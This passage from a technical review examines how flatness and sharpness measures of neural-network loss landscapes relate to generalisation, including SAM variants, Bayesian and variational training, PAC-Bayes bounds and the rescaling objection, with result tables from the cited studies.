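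In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) used the effective dimension to predict how well networks generalise. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. As the width grew, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Among networks wide enough to reach a low training loss, the effective dimension, computed from training data alone, followed the test loss. The widest networks had a lower effective dimension despite having more weights.

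They also varied the width and depth of a plain convolutional network together. Among networks with almost no training loss, the effective dimension again tracked generalisation. Wide, shallow networks had a high effective dimension and a high test loss, and both were lower in deeper networks. The comparison has to be limited to networks with low training loss, because a network that has learned nothing can also have a low effective dimension.

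Most directions in weight space might not matter to a network's predictions. When Maddox and colleagues moved the weights of trained networks along eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, the predictions hardly changed on either training or test data. They also proved that in linear models with a Gaussian prior, k weights and n < k examples, the posterior keeps the prior's full variance in k − n directions.

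These results support using the effective dimension to compare networks, but no network was trained to reduce it. If it were used as a penalty, its weight on eigenvalue λi would be c/(λi + c)², which is about 10,000 times smaller for an eigenvalue of 100 than for an eigenvalue of 1. The penalty would therefore affect λ1 even less than the log-determinant does. The effective dimension also depends on how the network is parametrised, and Maddox and colleagues compared only models with the same parametrisation.

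The choice of c can matter too. They computed only the leading eigenvalues, reasoning that the rest add little to the effective dimension. In the earlier example of ten million weights, with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest at 0.0001, the bulk would add about 909,000 when c = 0.001, and the outlier would add 1. Ignoring the bulk is safe only if its eigenvalues are so small relative to c that their total contribution is also small.

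### Training with the Laplace evidence

The log-determinant formula suggests training the weights to maximise the evidence, which would penalise all the eigenvalues at once. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, came close to this, but used the evidence to tune the settings of training rather than the weights. Their algorithm alternates between two kinds of update:

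1. Train the weights for several epochs on the ordinary loss with weight decay.
2. Estimate the evidence at the current weights, and use its gradient to update settings such as the prior precision of each layer.

The algorithm does not use the gradient of the log-determinant with respect to the weights, so curvature affects the weights only through the hyperparameters, mainly the strength of weight decay. With a single precision α, the evidence is highest where α|m|² equals the effective dimension. For weights of a given size, weight decay is therefore stronger when the data determine more directions.

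The determinant would be impossible to compute directly for a large network, so Immer and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix or the empirical Fisher, and approximate each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two small matrices. Multiplying each eigenvalue of one matrix by each eigenvalue of the other then gives the eigenvalues of the approximated block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the program decomposes two matrices with 1,000 rows each instead of one with a million.

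They trained around 40 networks per data set, with different widths, depths and architectures. Networks with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy, and among equally accurate networks the smaller ones tended to have higher evidence. In another test, a well-regularised network had higher evidence than an overfitted one with the same architecture and higher training accuracy. Using the evidence to select settings matched or beat cross-validation on standard regression and image tasks, without setting aside any data.

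The Laplace formula assumes that the weights are at a peak of the posterior, which is not true partway through training. Immer and colleagues tried a correction, but it needed more computation and worked poorly. The uncorrected version worked well enough in practice that *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) used the same alternating scheme to learn which input changes should leave a prediction unchanged.

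*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reviews objections to the Laplace evidence, which describes the loss around only one of many minima and is sensitive to the prior variance. In the example with ten million weights, raising α from 50 to 5,000 reduces the term ½Σ log(1 + Nλi/α), which includes the prior's constant, from about 9.5 to about 0.1 per training example. For comparison, guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3. The review also cites work in which the evidence performed poorly for choosing models, but concludes that the evidence is still a reasonable predictor of performance on new data.

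### Variational learning at the edge of stability

In variational learning with a fixed variance, the objective penalises the trace. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, found that noise in the updates also lowers the curvature at which training becomes unstable. The noise arises because, at each step, the method updates the mean m using the average gradient at k settings of the weights drawn from a Gaussian around m.

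The limit follows from a short calculation on a quadratic loss. A displacement ε changes the gradient by Hε. Let gi be the gradient's component along vi. Averaging over k draws leaves noise with variance λi²σ²/k in that component. A step with learning rate η then changes the expected loss along vi by

−ηgi² + ½η²λigi² + ½η²λi³σ²/k.

This is negative, so the expected loss falls, if

λi + λi³σ²/(kgi²) < 2/η.

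Without noise, this is the usual limit of 2/η. The table gives the limit on λ1 for η = 0.1.

| Standard deviation σ | Draws per step k | Gradient along v1 | Limit on λ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 15.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

The limit is lower with more noise, fewer draws or, as in SAM, a smaller gradient. If every direction meets the condition, the expected loss is guaranteed to fall, but it can also fall when one direction doesn't. On a quadratic, the limit approaches zero along with the gradient, so the weights keep moving randomly around the minimum and never settle exactly there.

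Ghosh and colleagues proposed that λ1 in a neural network hovers around this moving limit, as it does around 2/η in gradient descent. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with squared error, measuring λ1 at the mean of the Gaussian. In a fully connected network and a ResNet-20, λ1 followed the predicted limit closely. Both networks and a vision transformer ended with lower λ1 and higher test accuracy than under gradient descent. The same pattern appeared on images of clothing and house numbers.

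In the fully connected network, at learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the final λ1 fell as the noise variance increased or the number of draws decreased, until training diverged in the noisiest runs. Noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian, which occasionally produces very large displacements, lowered λ1 further and raised accuracy. In the vision transformer, λ1 often exceeded 2/η under gradient descent and the loss spiked, while weight noise made training more stable.

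The stability effect disappears as the number of draws grows, but the penalty in the objective remains. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the penalty with the loss (x² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1, both with curvature 8. Averaged over noise with variance 0.1, the loss has its minima at about 0.84 and −0.84. The original loss has a curvature of 4.4 at those points, so minimising even the exact average leads to a flatter point.

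In the earlier account of weight noise, Zhang and colleagues lowered the trace by cancelling Hε, but here the same term helps to reduce λ1 by lowering the stability limit. These findings can both be true because Zhang and colleagues compared traces, mostly in fine-tuned networks, whereas Ghosh and colleagues studied λ1 at the edge of stability. Gradient descent could also reach a lower λ1 with a larger learning rate, and these experiments do not show which method gives better accuracy.

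Ghosh and colleagues also tested IVON, a large-scale variational optimiser that learns a separate variance for each weight. IVON kept the sharpness below Adam's typical level, and shrinking its Gaussian over the weights raised the sharpness again. This sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian rescaled by the optimiser, so λ1 of the ordinary Hessian may not have fallen.

### SAM as a relaxation of Bayes

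Variational learning minimises the average loss around the weights, while SAM aims to minimise the highest loss within a radius ρ. *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (Möllenhoff and Khan, 2022) connects the two by writing the expected loss as a function of the Gaussian's parameters and replacing it with its convex lower bound, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. Minimising the resulting objective recovers a minimiser of SAM's objective, provided SAM's displacement has length ρ there. Here ρ has the same role as the standard deviation σ.

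The two methods still affect the eigenvalues differently, since Gaussian noise penalises the trace through the average loss and SAM penalises λ1 through the highest loss. Gaussian noise also moves the weights much further. With ten million weights, noise with σ = 0.05 moves them a distance of about 158, while SAM with ρ = 0.05 moves them 0.05.

Learning σ through the relaxed objective lets SAM also estimate uncertainty. Möllenhoff and Khan's method for this, bSAM, combines SAM's shifted gradient with a variance for each weight. They suggest that poor results from Bayesian training may come from its optimisation algorithms rather than from the simplicity of its Gaussian, since SAM works well with an equally simple Gaussian.

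### Methods that seek a flat posterior

Several methods add a flatness penalty to the one Bayesian training already contains. *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the training loss in the posterior with the highest loss within a radius ρ of the weights. This lowers the probability of weights in sharp regions, even if their own loss is low. In the Gaussian version, each step draws a noise vector, shifts the mean in the direction that increases the loss, as SAM does, and updates the mean with the gradient at the shifted point.

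They added this change to four existing methods for obtaining multiple networks. Dropout sampling keeps dropout on during prediction, and a deep ensemble trains several networks separately. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to every training step to sample weights from the posterior. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD produces during training. The table gives results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100.

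| Base method | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, flat-seeking | ECE, standard | ECE, flat-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 82.30% | 83.24% | 0.057 | 0.025 |
| Deep ensemble | 83.04% | 84.52% | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| SGLD | 81.38% | 82.12% | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| SWAG | 82.23% | 83.57% | 0.011 | 0.020 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but SWAG's calibration got worse. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.24 points. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the highest rise in loss within a radius for five sampled networks, but did not measure eigenvalues. The rise in loss was lower for the flat-seeking version of SWAG. The method minimises this quantity, so the result shows that the optimisation works but not that flatness caused the gains.

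*Flat Posterior Does Matter For Bayesian Model Averaging* (Lim, Yeom and colleagues, 2024) introduces FP-BMA, which shifts the whole distribution over the weights instead of a single setting of them. The method searches for a distribution with a high loss and a small Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current one, then updates the current distribution with the gradient at the shifted one. The divergence accounts for changes in the variances as well as the means.

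They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class and measured λ1. For the Bayesian methods, they averaged λ1 over networks sampled from the posterior.

| Method | Description | λ1 | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Single network | 560 | 55.52% | 0.062 |
| SAM | Single network | 382 | 56.54% | 0.129 |
| bSAM | SAM with learned variances | 533 | 56.56% | 0.083 |
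| MOPED | Variational, prior from a pretrained network | 687 | 57.29% | 0.093 |
| PTL | Sampling, prior from pretraining | 559 | 57.26% | 0.116 |
| Entropy-MCMC | Sampling, guided towards flat regions | 541 | 56.69% | 0.142 |
| SWAG | Gaussian fitted to SGD's path | 602 | 56.31% | 0.094 |
| F-SWAG | Flat-seeking SWAG | 362 | 57.65% | 0.075 |
| FP-BMA | Shifted distribution, with SWAG | 275 | 61.79% | 0.026 |

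FP-BMA had the lowest λ1, the highest accuracy and the best calibration, but its accuracy varied by 4.3 points between runs, so its lead is uncertain. Among the other eight methods, the correlation between λ1 and accuracy is only about −0.2. MOPED had the highest λ1 but was more accurate than SAM.

For networks trained from scratch, FP-BMA raised SWAG's accuracy from 88.95% to 89.84% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.48% to 63.63% on CIFAR-100. Calibration improved on CIFAR-10 but worsened on CIFAR-100, where ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.052. SGD reached only 83.28% on CIFAR-10 here, compared with about 95% for the same type of network in the SAM experiments, so there was unusually large room to improve.

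Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, start from SGLD. In the long run, SGLD visits weights with a probability proportional to exp(−βL), where a larger β concentrates the visits on weights with a lower loss. The new method, fSGLD, also adds noise to the weights before computing each gradient. If the noise is small enough, the weights then approximately follow a distribution proportional to

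exp(−β[L + ½σ²·trace(H)]),

which gives more probability to flat regions. Each step still needs only one gradient.

The two noise levels are linked by σ = β^(−0.275). A larger β makes the approximation more accurate but weakens the penalty. With β = 50,000, for example, σ is 0.051 and the trace has a weight of 0.0013. Bruno and colleagues varied σ and β separately and found the best performance in the range their theory allows.

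With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fSGLD reached 95.73% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.144 on test images, compared with cross-entropies of 0.167 for SGLD and 0.166 for SAM. A second experiment used versions of the CIFAR data with human labelling mistakes. The table gives the results for ResNet-34.

| Method | CIFAR-10, noisy labels | CIFAR-100, noisy labels | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 89.31% | 58.47% | 22.0 |
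| SAM | 91.53% | 59.18% | 41.3 |
| Adaptive SAM | 91.73% | 60.79% | 41.4 |
| fSGLD | 91.37% | 61.51% | 23.7 |

On noisy CIFAR-10, fSGLD also ended with a much lower λ1 and trace than SGD or SGLD. It achieved most of SAM's gain on that dataset and more than SAM's gain on CIFAR-100, while taking little more time than SGD. The comparison with noisy labels includes neither SGLD nor weight noise alone, so it does not show which source of noise produced the gain.

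*Improving Generalization with Flat Hilbert Bayesian Inference* (Truong, Tran et al., 2025) extends the approach to a group of networks that train together. Its update steers the networks away from sharp regions and keeps them different from one another. The method outperformed nine others on a benchmark of 19 image datasets.

### Why most approximate posteriors are not flat

Lim and colleagues conclude that most approximate Bayesian methods fail to find flat posteriors. In their fine-tuning results, bSAM, PTL and Entropy-MCMC had about the same λ1 as SGD, and SWAG and MOPED had a higher one. These results don't necessarily contradict the derivation in which Bayesian training penalises curvature, because it predicts only a very weak effect on λ1 when the covariance is free to adapt. With N = 100, as in the fine-tuning experiment, the weight on an eigenvalue of 560 is at most 0.000009, about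 140 times smaller than the weight of SAM's λ1 penalty with ρ = 0.05.

Some of the methods do not minimise the variational objective. SWAG, for example, fits its Gaussian to the path of ordinary SGD, so the Gaussian does not penalise the eigenvalues during training. For large networks, Lim and colleagues used distributions only for the parameters of the last layer and the normalisation layers, which limits the effect of any Bayesian penalty on the rest of the network.

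The way they measured λ1 also matters, because they averaged it over sampled networks, whereas the derivation concerns the Hessian at the mean. A sampled network usually has a higher training loss than the mean and makes less confident predictions, which tends to increase the curvature of cross-entropy. This could also partly explain why λ1 correlated strongly with test error among 30 networks sampled from one SWAG posterior. Networks far from the mean may be both sharper and less accurate because they fit the data less well.

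The clearest reductions in λ1 came from variational learning with a fixed variance and from methods with an added flatness penalty. This fits the derivation, since a fixed Gaussian cannot become narrower along v1 to avoid the penalty for high curvature. A direct test would be to train the same network with fixed and with learned variances, then compare λ1, the trace and the log-determinant at the mean. If the derivation describes real training, λ1 should be higher with learned variances than with fixed ones, even when learning them lowers the log-determinant.

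## Generalisation bounds and the rescaling objection

Variational learning minimises the average loss under weight noise plus a divergence from the prior. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds combine the same two quantities into an upper limit on the loss on new data, and they are the main theoretical argument for penalising curvature. The main objection is that rescaling a network's weights can make λ1 arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

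### How a PAC-Bayes bound works

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network whose weights come at random from a distribution Q. The argument has four steps:

1. Before seeing any data, choose a prior distribution P over the weights, such as a Gaussian centred on the initial weights θ0.
2. Collect n training examples. For weights chosen in advance, the average loss on these examples usually differs from the expected loss on new data by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The same is true on average over P.
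3. Train the network, and let Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ, with variance σ² for every weight.
4. Add a correction for the fact that Q depends on the training examples. The correction grows with KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between Q and P.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss under noise ≤ training loss under noise + √[(KL + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

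apart from a small term inside the root that grows with log n. Both losses are averages over Q, and the test loss is the expected loss on new data.

If P has variance σ0² and the network has d weights,

KL = ½d(σ²/σ0² − 1 − log(σ²/σ0²)) + |θ − θ0|²/(2σ0²).

Each weight adds about 1.81 to the KL if σ is a tenth of σ0, but only 0.32 if σ is half of σ0, so more noise makes the correction smaller. More noise also raises the training loss, by about ½σ² times the trace of H. This trace is smaller at a flat solution, which can therefore have more noise for the same rise in training loss, and so a lower bound.

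### From the trace to the largest eigenvalue

Luo and colleagues, who developed Eigen-SAM, use this argument to bound the test loss of the network without noise. They assume that noise does not lower the test loss on average, and they replace the trace with dλ1, which is at least as large because no eigenvalue exceeds λ1. Their bound is

test loss ≤ L(θ) + ½dσ²λ1 + Cd³σ³/6 + (M/2√n)·√[d log(1 + |θ|²/(dσ²)) + …],

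where M is the largest possible loss, C limits the third derivatives, and the dots stand for terms that grow at most logarithmically. Cross-entropy has no largest value, so the bound covers only a capped version of it.

Luo and colleagues prefer λ1 to the trace because the trace grows with the number of weights, which makes networks of different sizes hard to compare. But their bound multiplies λ1 by the number of weights, d, and is looser than a bound that uses the trace. In the earlier example of ten million weights, with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest at 0.0001, the trace is about 1,100 and dλ1 is a billion. The theorem therefore supports penalising the trace more than it supports penalising λ1.

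### The bound for ResNet-18

In its standard form, ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, and the CIFAR training sets have 50,000 images. With these numbers, the last term of the bound is at least

7.65 M √log(1 + |θ|²/(dσ²)).

The fraction is the squared ratio of the length of the weight vector to the typical length of the noise, σ√d. If the noise is a tenth as long as the weight vector, the term is 16 times the largest possible loss, M. If they are equally long, it is 6.4M. The term falls below M only when the noise is more than 7.6 times as long as the weight vector.

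With so much noise, the curvature term would be about 29λ1 even for a weight vector of length 1, or 4,800 for the λ1 of 167 that Deng and Pang measured after training with SAM. The third-derivative term is worse still, at about 3 × 10¹⁶ times C when σ = 0.05. No choice of σ brings the bound below any realistic M, so the bound is vacuous.

Such a bound can still support the weaker argument that robustness to weight noise would limit the test loss if the bound's other terms were small. It cannot show which of two networks has the lower test loss, because the network with the smaller bound may still have the higher loss, especially when both bounds exceed the largest possible loss.

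Other choices of Q can give informative bounds. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) cites 2017 work by Dziugaite and Roy, who obtained such bounds for networks on MNIST by optimising the bound directly. Much of the factor d comes from giving every weight the same variance. If Q is instead a Gaussian that is as wide as the prior in flat directions, the KL term comes mainly from the directions that the data determine. This choice leads back to the log-determinant of Bayesian training, which penalises λ1 only very weakly.

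### A bound with the determinant

Jia and Su derive a bound from the determinant of the Fisher matrix, the quantity that they later replaced with the trace for training. Their prior is uniform over a small region of volume V around the minimum, and Q covers the same region but favours weights with a lower training loss. The correction is

2√[(2L(θ) + 2A + log(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)], with A ≈ (d/34)·V^(2/d)·(det F)^(1/d).

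The last factor is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues, so for a fixed volume, halving any eigenvalue lowers the bound equally.

The proof assumes that the loss is quadratic within the region and that each minimum is isolated, so that no eigenvalue is zero. The two-weight model f(x) = abx violates the second assumption because its minima form a valley, and the determinant is zero at all of them. Jia and Su argue that skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, remove the usual causes of zero eigenvalues, such as dead or duplicate units. Skip connections do not remove the zero eigenvalues that arise when there are too few training examples to determine every weight, so Jia and Su have to imagine a training set with as many examples as weights to estimate the determinant.

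The prior is another problem, because PAC-Bayes theorems normally require one chosen before seeing the data, but here the training loss defines the region the prior covers. A prior placed around the trained solution also leaves out the effect of searching for that solution, which is a large part of what a generalisation bound should measure.

### The soft rank

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that flatness matters for generalisation but that λ1 and the trace measure it badly. They start from an extension of the Takeuchi information criterion, a classical result in statistics. As the number of training examples grows, the expected generalisation gap approaches

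trace(C(H + cI)⁻¹)/n,

up to an error proportional to c, the weight-decay coefficient. Here C is the average of ggᵀ with true labels, and both C and H are averages over all possible data rather than the training set.

If C equals H, the gap becomes (1/n)Σλi/(λi + c). Shoham and colleagues call the sum the soft rank, which is the effective dimension from Bayesian training with the weight-decay coefficient as the constant c. They prove that C, F and H are equal for standard losses if the network is calibrated and its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the first and second derivatives of its outputs.

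An eigenvalue far above c therefore adds about 1/n to the gap, however large it is. The result supports flattening the bulk of the spectrum and gives almost no reason to penalise λ1.

It also shows a problem with the usual explanation for flat minima, which assumes the same shift between training and test loss for sharp and flat minima. Without weight decay, the trained weights miss the best ones along vi by a random amount with variance 1/(nλi), so the shift is smaller in sharper directions. The expected excess loss is ½λi times this variance, or 1/(2n), in every direction. Shoham and colleagues point out that sharp minima would be better if the aim were to estimate the weights themselves.

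For uncalibrated networks, the soft rank is multiplied by the ratio of the squared prediction error to the network's own uncertainty. This factor is almost impossible to estimate from training data. In an overfitted network, it approaches zero on the training set but becomes very large on new data, where the network makes confident mistakes.

Shoham and colleagues tested the soft rank on small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and street-view house numbers, varying the training-set size, weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They computed this and other measures from the Fisher matrix on the training data. The Kendall rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.84 for the soft rank, 0.82 for the log-determinant, 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for λ1. The soft rank's correlation fell to 0.78 with a Kronecker approximation of the matrix and to 0.68 with only the diagonal. It was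 also weaker among networks that were more overfitted or less well calibrated.

The comparison favours the soft rank and the log-determinant because both formulas contain the weight-decay coefficient, which varied between the networks and directly affects the gap. No baseline used that coefficient alone. The experiments also measured the soft rank without using it as a penalty.

### The same function at different sharpness

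Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that two networks can compute the same function but differ greatly in sharpness. The minima (1, 1) and (4, ¼) of the two-weight model are an example, because multiplying a by 4 and dividing b by 4 leaves ab unchanged. A penalty that moves the weights from (4, ¼) to (1, 1) lowers λ1 from 16.06 to 2 without changing any prediction, so the accuracy stays the same.

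The usual explanation also fails in this example. If the target on new data is 1.1 instead of 1, the loss is 0.005 at both points. The valley of minima has moved 0.071 away from (1, 1) but only 0.025 away from (4, ¼), and the shorter distance offsets the higher curvature there.

Networks with ReLU have the same freedom, since max(0, αz) = α max(0, z) for any positive α. Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the output unchanged. This divides the incoming weights' block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the outgoing weights' block by α². Dinh and colleagues use this to prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with arbitrarily large λ1. The rescaling can also be applied to a single hidden unit.

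Other definitions of flatness have similar problems:

- **Many large eigenvalues.** In a deeper network, shrinking every layer except the smallest one, and enlarging that one to compensate, can make most of the non-zero eigenvalues large. Allowing for a few outliers therefore does not avoid the objection.
- **Highest loss within a radius.** At (0.1, 10) in the two-weight model, a step of length 0.1 sets a to zero, and the output becomes zero for every input. This affects the objective that motivated SAM.
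- **Volume of the low-loss region.** Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness by the size of the connected region in which the loss stays low. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this region has infinite volume around every minimum at which neither layer is zero, so all these minima count as equally flat.

A change of coordinates can even alter the relative curvature of two minima. If a program stores a weight w as u, with w = u³, the curvature at a minimum is multiplied by (3u²)². Two minima at w = 1 and w = 8 with equal curvature in w then have curvatures in u that differ by a factor of 16. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness has no link to generalisation until one specifies the parametrisation.

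### Networks with normalisation

Weight normalisation writes a weight vector as w = s·v/|v| and trains the length s and the vector v. Multiplying v by 10 leaves the output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Rescaling v can therefore make any minimum arbitrarily sharp or flat with respect to v without changing the network's output. Dinh and colleagues expect similar behaviour with batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the preceding weights, except for the effect of a small constant added for numerical stability.

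Jia and Su argue that batch normalisation weakens the objection, because it shifts the inputs of ReLU and so breaks ReLU's scaling rule. But the weights before the normalisation step can then be rescaled on their own without changing the function. Training could therefore lower a curvature penalty partly by enlarging these weights, although weight decay opposes this growth.

### The limits of the objection

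The objection proves that a good solution need not be flat, but not that the sharp solutions found by ordinary training are as good as the flat ones. As Jia and Su argue, small initial weights and weight decay make training unlikely to produce two copies of one network at very different scales. In the two-weight model, the trace equals the squared length of the weight vector, so weight decay alone favours (1, 1) over (4, ¼). Shoham and colleagues similarly point out that rescaling changes the weight-decay term but not the training loss.

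Rescaling a ReLU network without normalisation also cannot make it arbitrarily flat. If the two layers contribute A and B to the trace, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α changes the trace to A/α² + α²B, which is never below 2√(AB). A trace penalty can bring the trace down to this minimum without changing the function. Reducing it further requires changing the function, and only this further reduction can affect accuracy. A measured fall in λ1 or the trace combines both kinds of reduction.

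The soft rank is less sensitive to scale. As c approaches zero, the soft rank approaches the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which rescaling cannot change. At a fixed c, rescaling can still change the soft rank when many eigenvalues are close to c. For example, if c = 0.001, multiplying an eigenvalue of 0.001 by 16 raises its contribution from 0.5 to 0.94.

### Adaptive SAM

Adaptive SAM limits the change in each weight relative to that weight's size. In the two-weight model, changing a by a fraction s and b by a fraction t gives the output ab(1 + s)(1 + t)x, which depends on the weights only through ab. With respect to these relative changes, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at every minimum, including (4, ¼). The method is invariant to any rescaling of the weights by constants, whether by layer, by unit or before a normalisation step, but not to other changes of coordinates. For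 example, storing a weight as u = w + 3 changes its size and therefore the allowed perturbation.

In *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, Jang, Lee and colleagues compared adaptive SAM with SGD, SAM and their own method. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Network and data | SGD | SAM | Adaptive SAM | Information-geometric penalty |
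|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.13 | 98.62 | 98.65 | 98.65 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 92.75 | 93.61 | 93.78 | 93.81 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 94.08 | 95.22 | 95.36 | 94.96 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.98 | 96.70 | 97.03 | 96.57 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 72.25 | 73.69 | 73.61 | 74.24 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 73.14 | 75.90 | 75.87 | 76.07 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.55 | 82.20 | 82.38 | 82.44 |

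Adaptive SAM clearly beat SGD, but it led plain SAM by at most 0.33 points and was slightly behind it in two rows, with most standard errors between 0.05 and 0.3 points. Its lead over plain SAM was larger in the noisy-label experiment by Bruno and colleagues, at 1.6 points on CIFAR-100. If scale dependence seriously harmed SAM in practice, removing it should have helped more on clean data.

### Fisher SAM and information-geometric sharpness

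Fisher SAM measures a displacement d by dᵀFd instead of by its length. This quantity is about twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, and it does not depend on the coordinates used for the weights. With the exact Fisher matrix, the uphill step points along F⁻¹g instead of g. As long as the displacement is small, this step changes the network in the same way under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

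Jang and colleagues build their measure, information-geometric sharpness, on the same idea. The measure is the average of gᵀF†g over the training examples, where g is the gradient for the true label and F† is the pseudo-inverse of F, which inverts F only in directions with non-zero eigenvalues. A change of coordinates alters g and F in ways that cancel. When Jang and colleagues applied several nonlinear changes of coordinates, the trace and three earlier scale-invariant measures changed greatly, while theirs stayed the same.

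This invariance can make the penalty redundant. In the two-weight model, information-geometric sharpness equals the squared error, (ab − 1)², so it is zero at every minimum. It has the same value at (1, 1) and (4, ¼), as intended, but penalising it adds nothing to the ordinary loss. In larger networks it provides more information than the loss because it weights the examples differently. Its formula resembles the Takeuchi criterion, with F in place of H and training data in place of new data. On CIFAR-10, information-geometric sharpness had a correlation of 0.61 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.54 for the trace.

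To train with this penalty, Jang and colleagues minimise the loss at θ + ρF†g, which to first order adds ρgᵀF†g to the batch loss. They use a Kronecker-based approximation of F, so the trained version may not have the exact invariance of the theory. The penalty beat SGD in all seven rows of the table and SAM in five, by at most 0.55 points. These results are also indirect evidence about Fisher SAM, which shifts the parameters in the same direction.

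### Relative flatness

*FAM* (Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues, 2023) penalises a measure called relative flatness on one layer, usually the one before the output. In simplified form, the measure is the squared norm of the layer's weights times the trace of the layer's Hessian. Multiplying the layer's weights by α multiplies the first factor by α² and divides the second by α², so the product is unchanged. In the two-weight model, the measure for weight a is a²b², which equals 1 at every minimum.

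The full version treats each pair of units in the next layer separately. Rescaling whole layers or individual units in the next layer does not change it, but rescaling individual units that feed into the penalised layer can. Suppose one output unit has two incoming weights of 1, each with curvature 1. The measure is the sum of the squared weights times the sum of the curvatures, or (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4. Doubling one weight and halving the signal it receives leaves the output unchanged but raises the measure to (4 + 1)(¼ + 1) = 6.25. Relative flatness also changed under the nonlinear coordinates of Jang and colleagues.

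Earlier work by Petzka and colleagues connects relative flatness to the generalisation gap, provided that the training data are representative and that labels do not change under small changes to the layer's features. Adilova and colleagues report these test accuracies in per cent:

| Network and data | No penalty | SAM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.53 | 95.61 | 95.62 |
| EfficientNet-B7, pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 84.48 | 85.72 | 87.2 |
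| Wide ResNet, house numbers | 97.72 | 97.84 | 97.81 |
| Wide ResNet, FashionMNIST | 94.57 | 94.99 | 94.6 |

Only the gain on CIFAR-100 is large. When Adilova and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.8% with FAM, with a standard deviation of nearly two points between runs. Training with FAM could take 20% to 40% longer than ordinary training or SAM.

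Adilova and colleagues also trained a network to repair three-dimensional images of damaged skulls. FAM raised the overlap with the true shape from 0.646 to 0.718. But the strongest penalty scored as well as any other setting, and they suspect that it made the network produce the same skull for every input. A weaker penalty that they recommend gave identical scores on two sets with different damage, perhaps for the same reason. The skull result is therefore poor evidence of better generalisation.

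### Fisher-geometric sharpness

Ahmed and colleagues propose trace(F⁻¹H), the trace of the Hessian measured relative to the Fisher matrix. If F is exact, no smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters this measure at a minimum. It requires every eigenvalue of F to be positive, which is not the case when a network has more weights than the data determine. With squared error and a perfect fit, H equals F, so the measure equals the number of weights. If a pseudo-inverse replaces F⁻¹, it equals the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which is 1 at every minimum of the two-weight model.

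The theory built on this measure has two further problems. Ahmed and colleagues state that their PAC-Bayes bound rises with sharpness, but sharpness is in the denominator of the formula, so the bound falls as sharpness rises. They also argue that SGD favours minima with low Fisher-geometric sharpness, but the preference they derive depends only on the determinant of H. They introduce the Fisher matrix by multiplying and dividing by its determinant, as they acknowledge.

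In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonals of the two matrices and add a small damping constant to each diagonal entry of F to avoid division by zero. On MNIST, the resulting measure is about 500 times the ordinary trace at every batch size, for both SGD and Adam. A nearly constant ratio would be expected if the damping constant were much larger than most of the Fisher entries. The measure would then be the ordinary trace multiplied by a constant, with little of the intended invariance. On CIFAR-10, the highest learning rate gave both the lowest sharpness and the lowest accuracy, 60.9%, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They did not use the measure as a penalty, so the effect of penalising it on accuracy is unknown.

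## Measured links between sharpness and test accuracy

The rescaling objection proves that a sharp network can be accurate. Whether the sharp networks that ordinary training produces are less accurate than the flat ones is a matter for experiment. The experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Sharpness predicts accuracy.** Testing this takes many trained networks, ranked by sharpness on the training data and by error on new data.
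- **A penalty lowers sharpness.** This takes networks trained with and without the penalty at the same learning rate and batch size, because both settings affect λ1.
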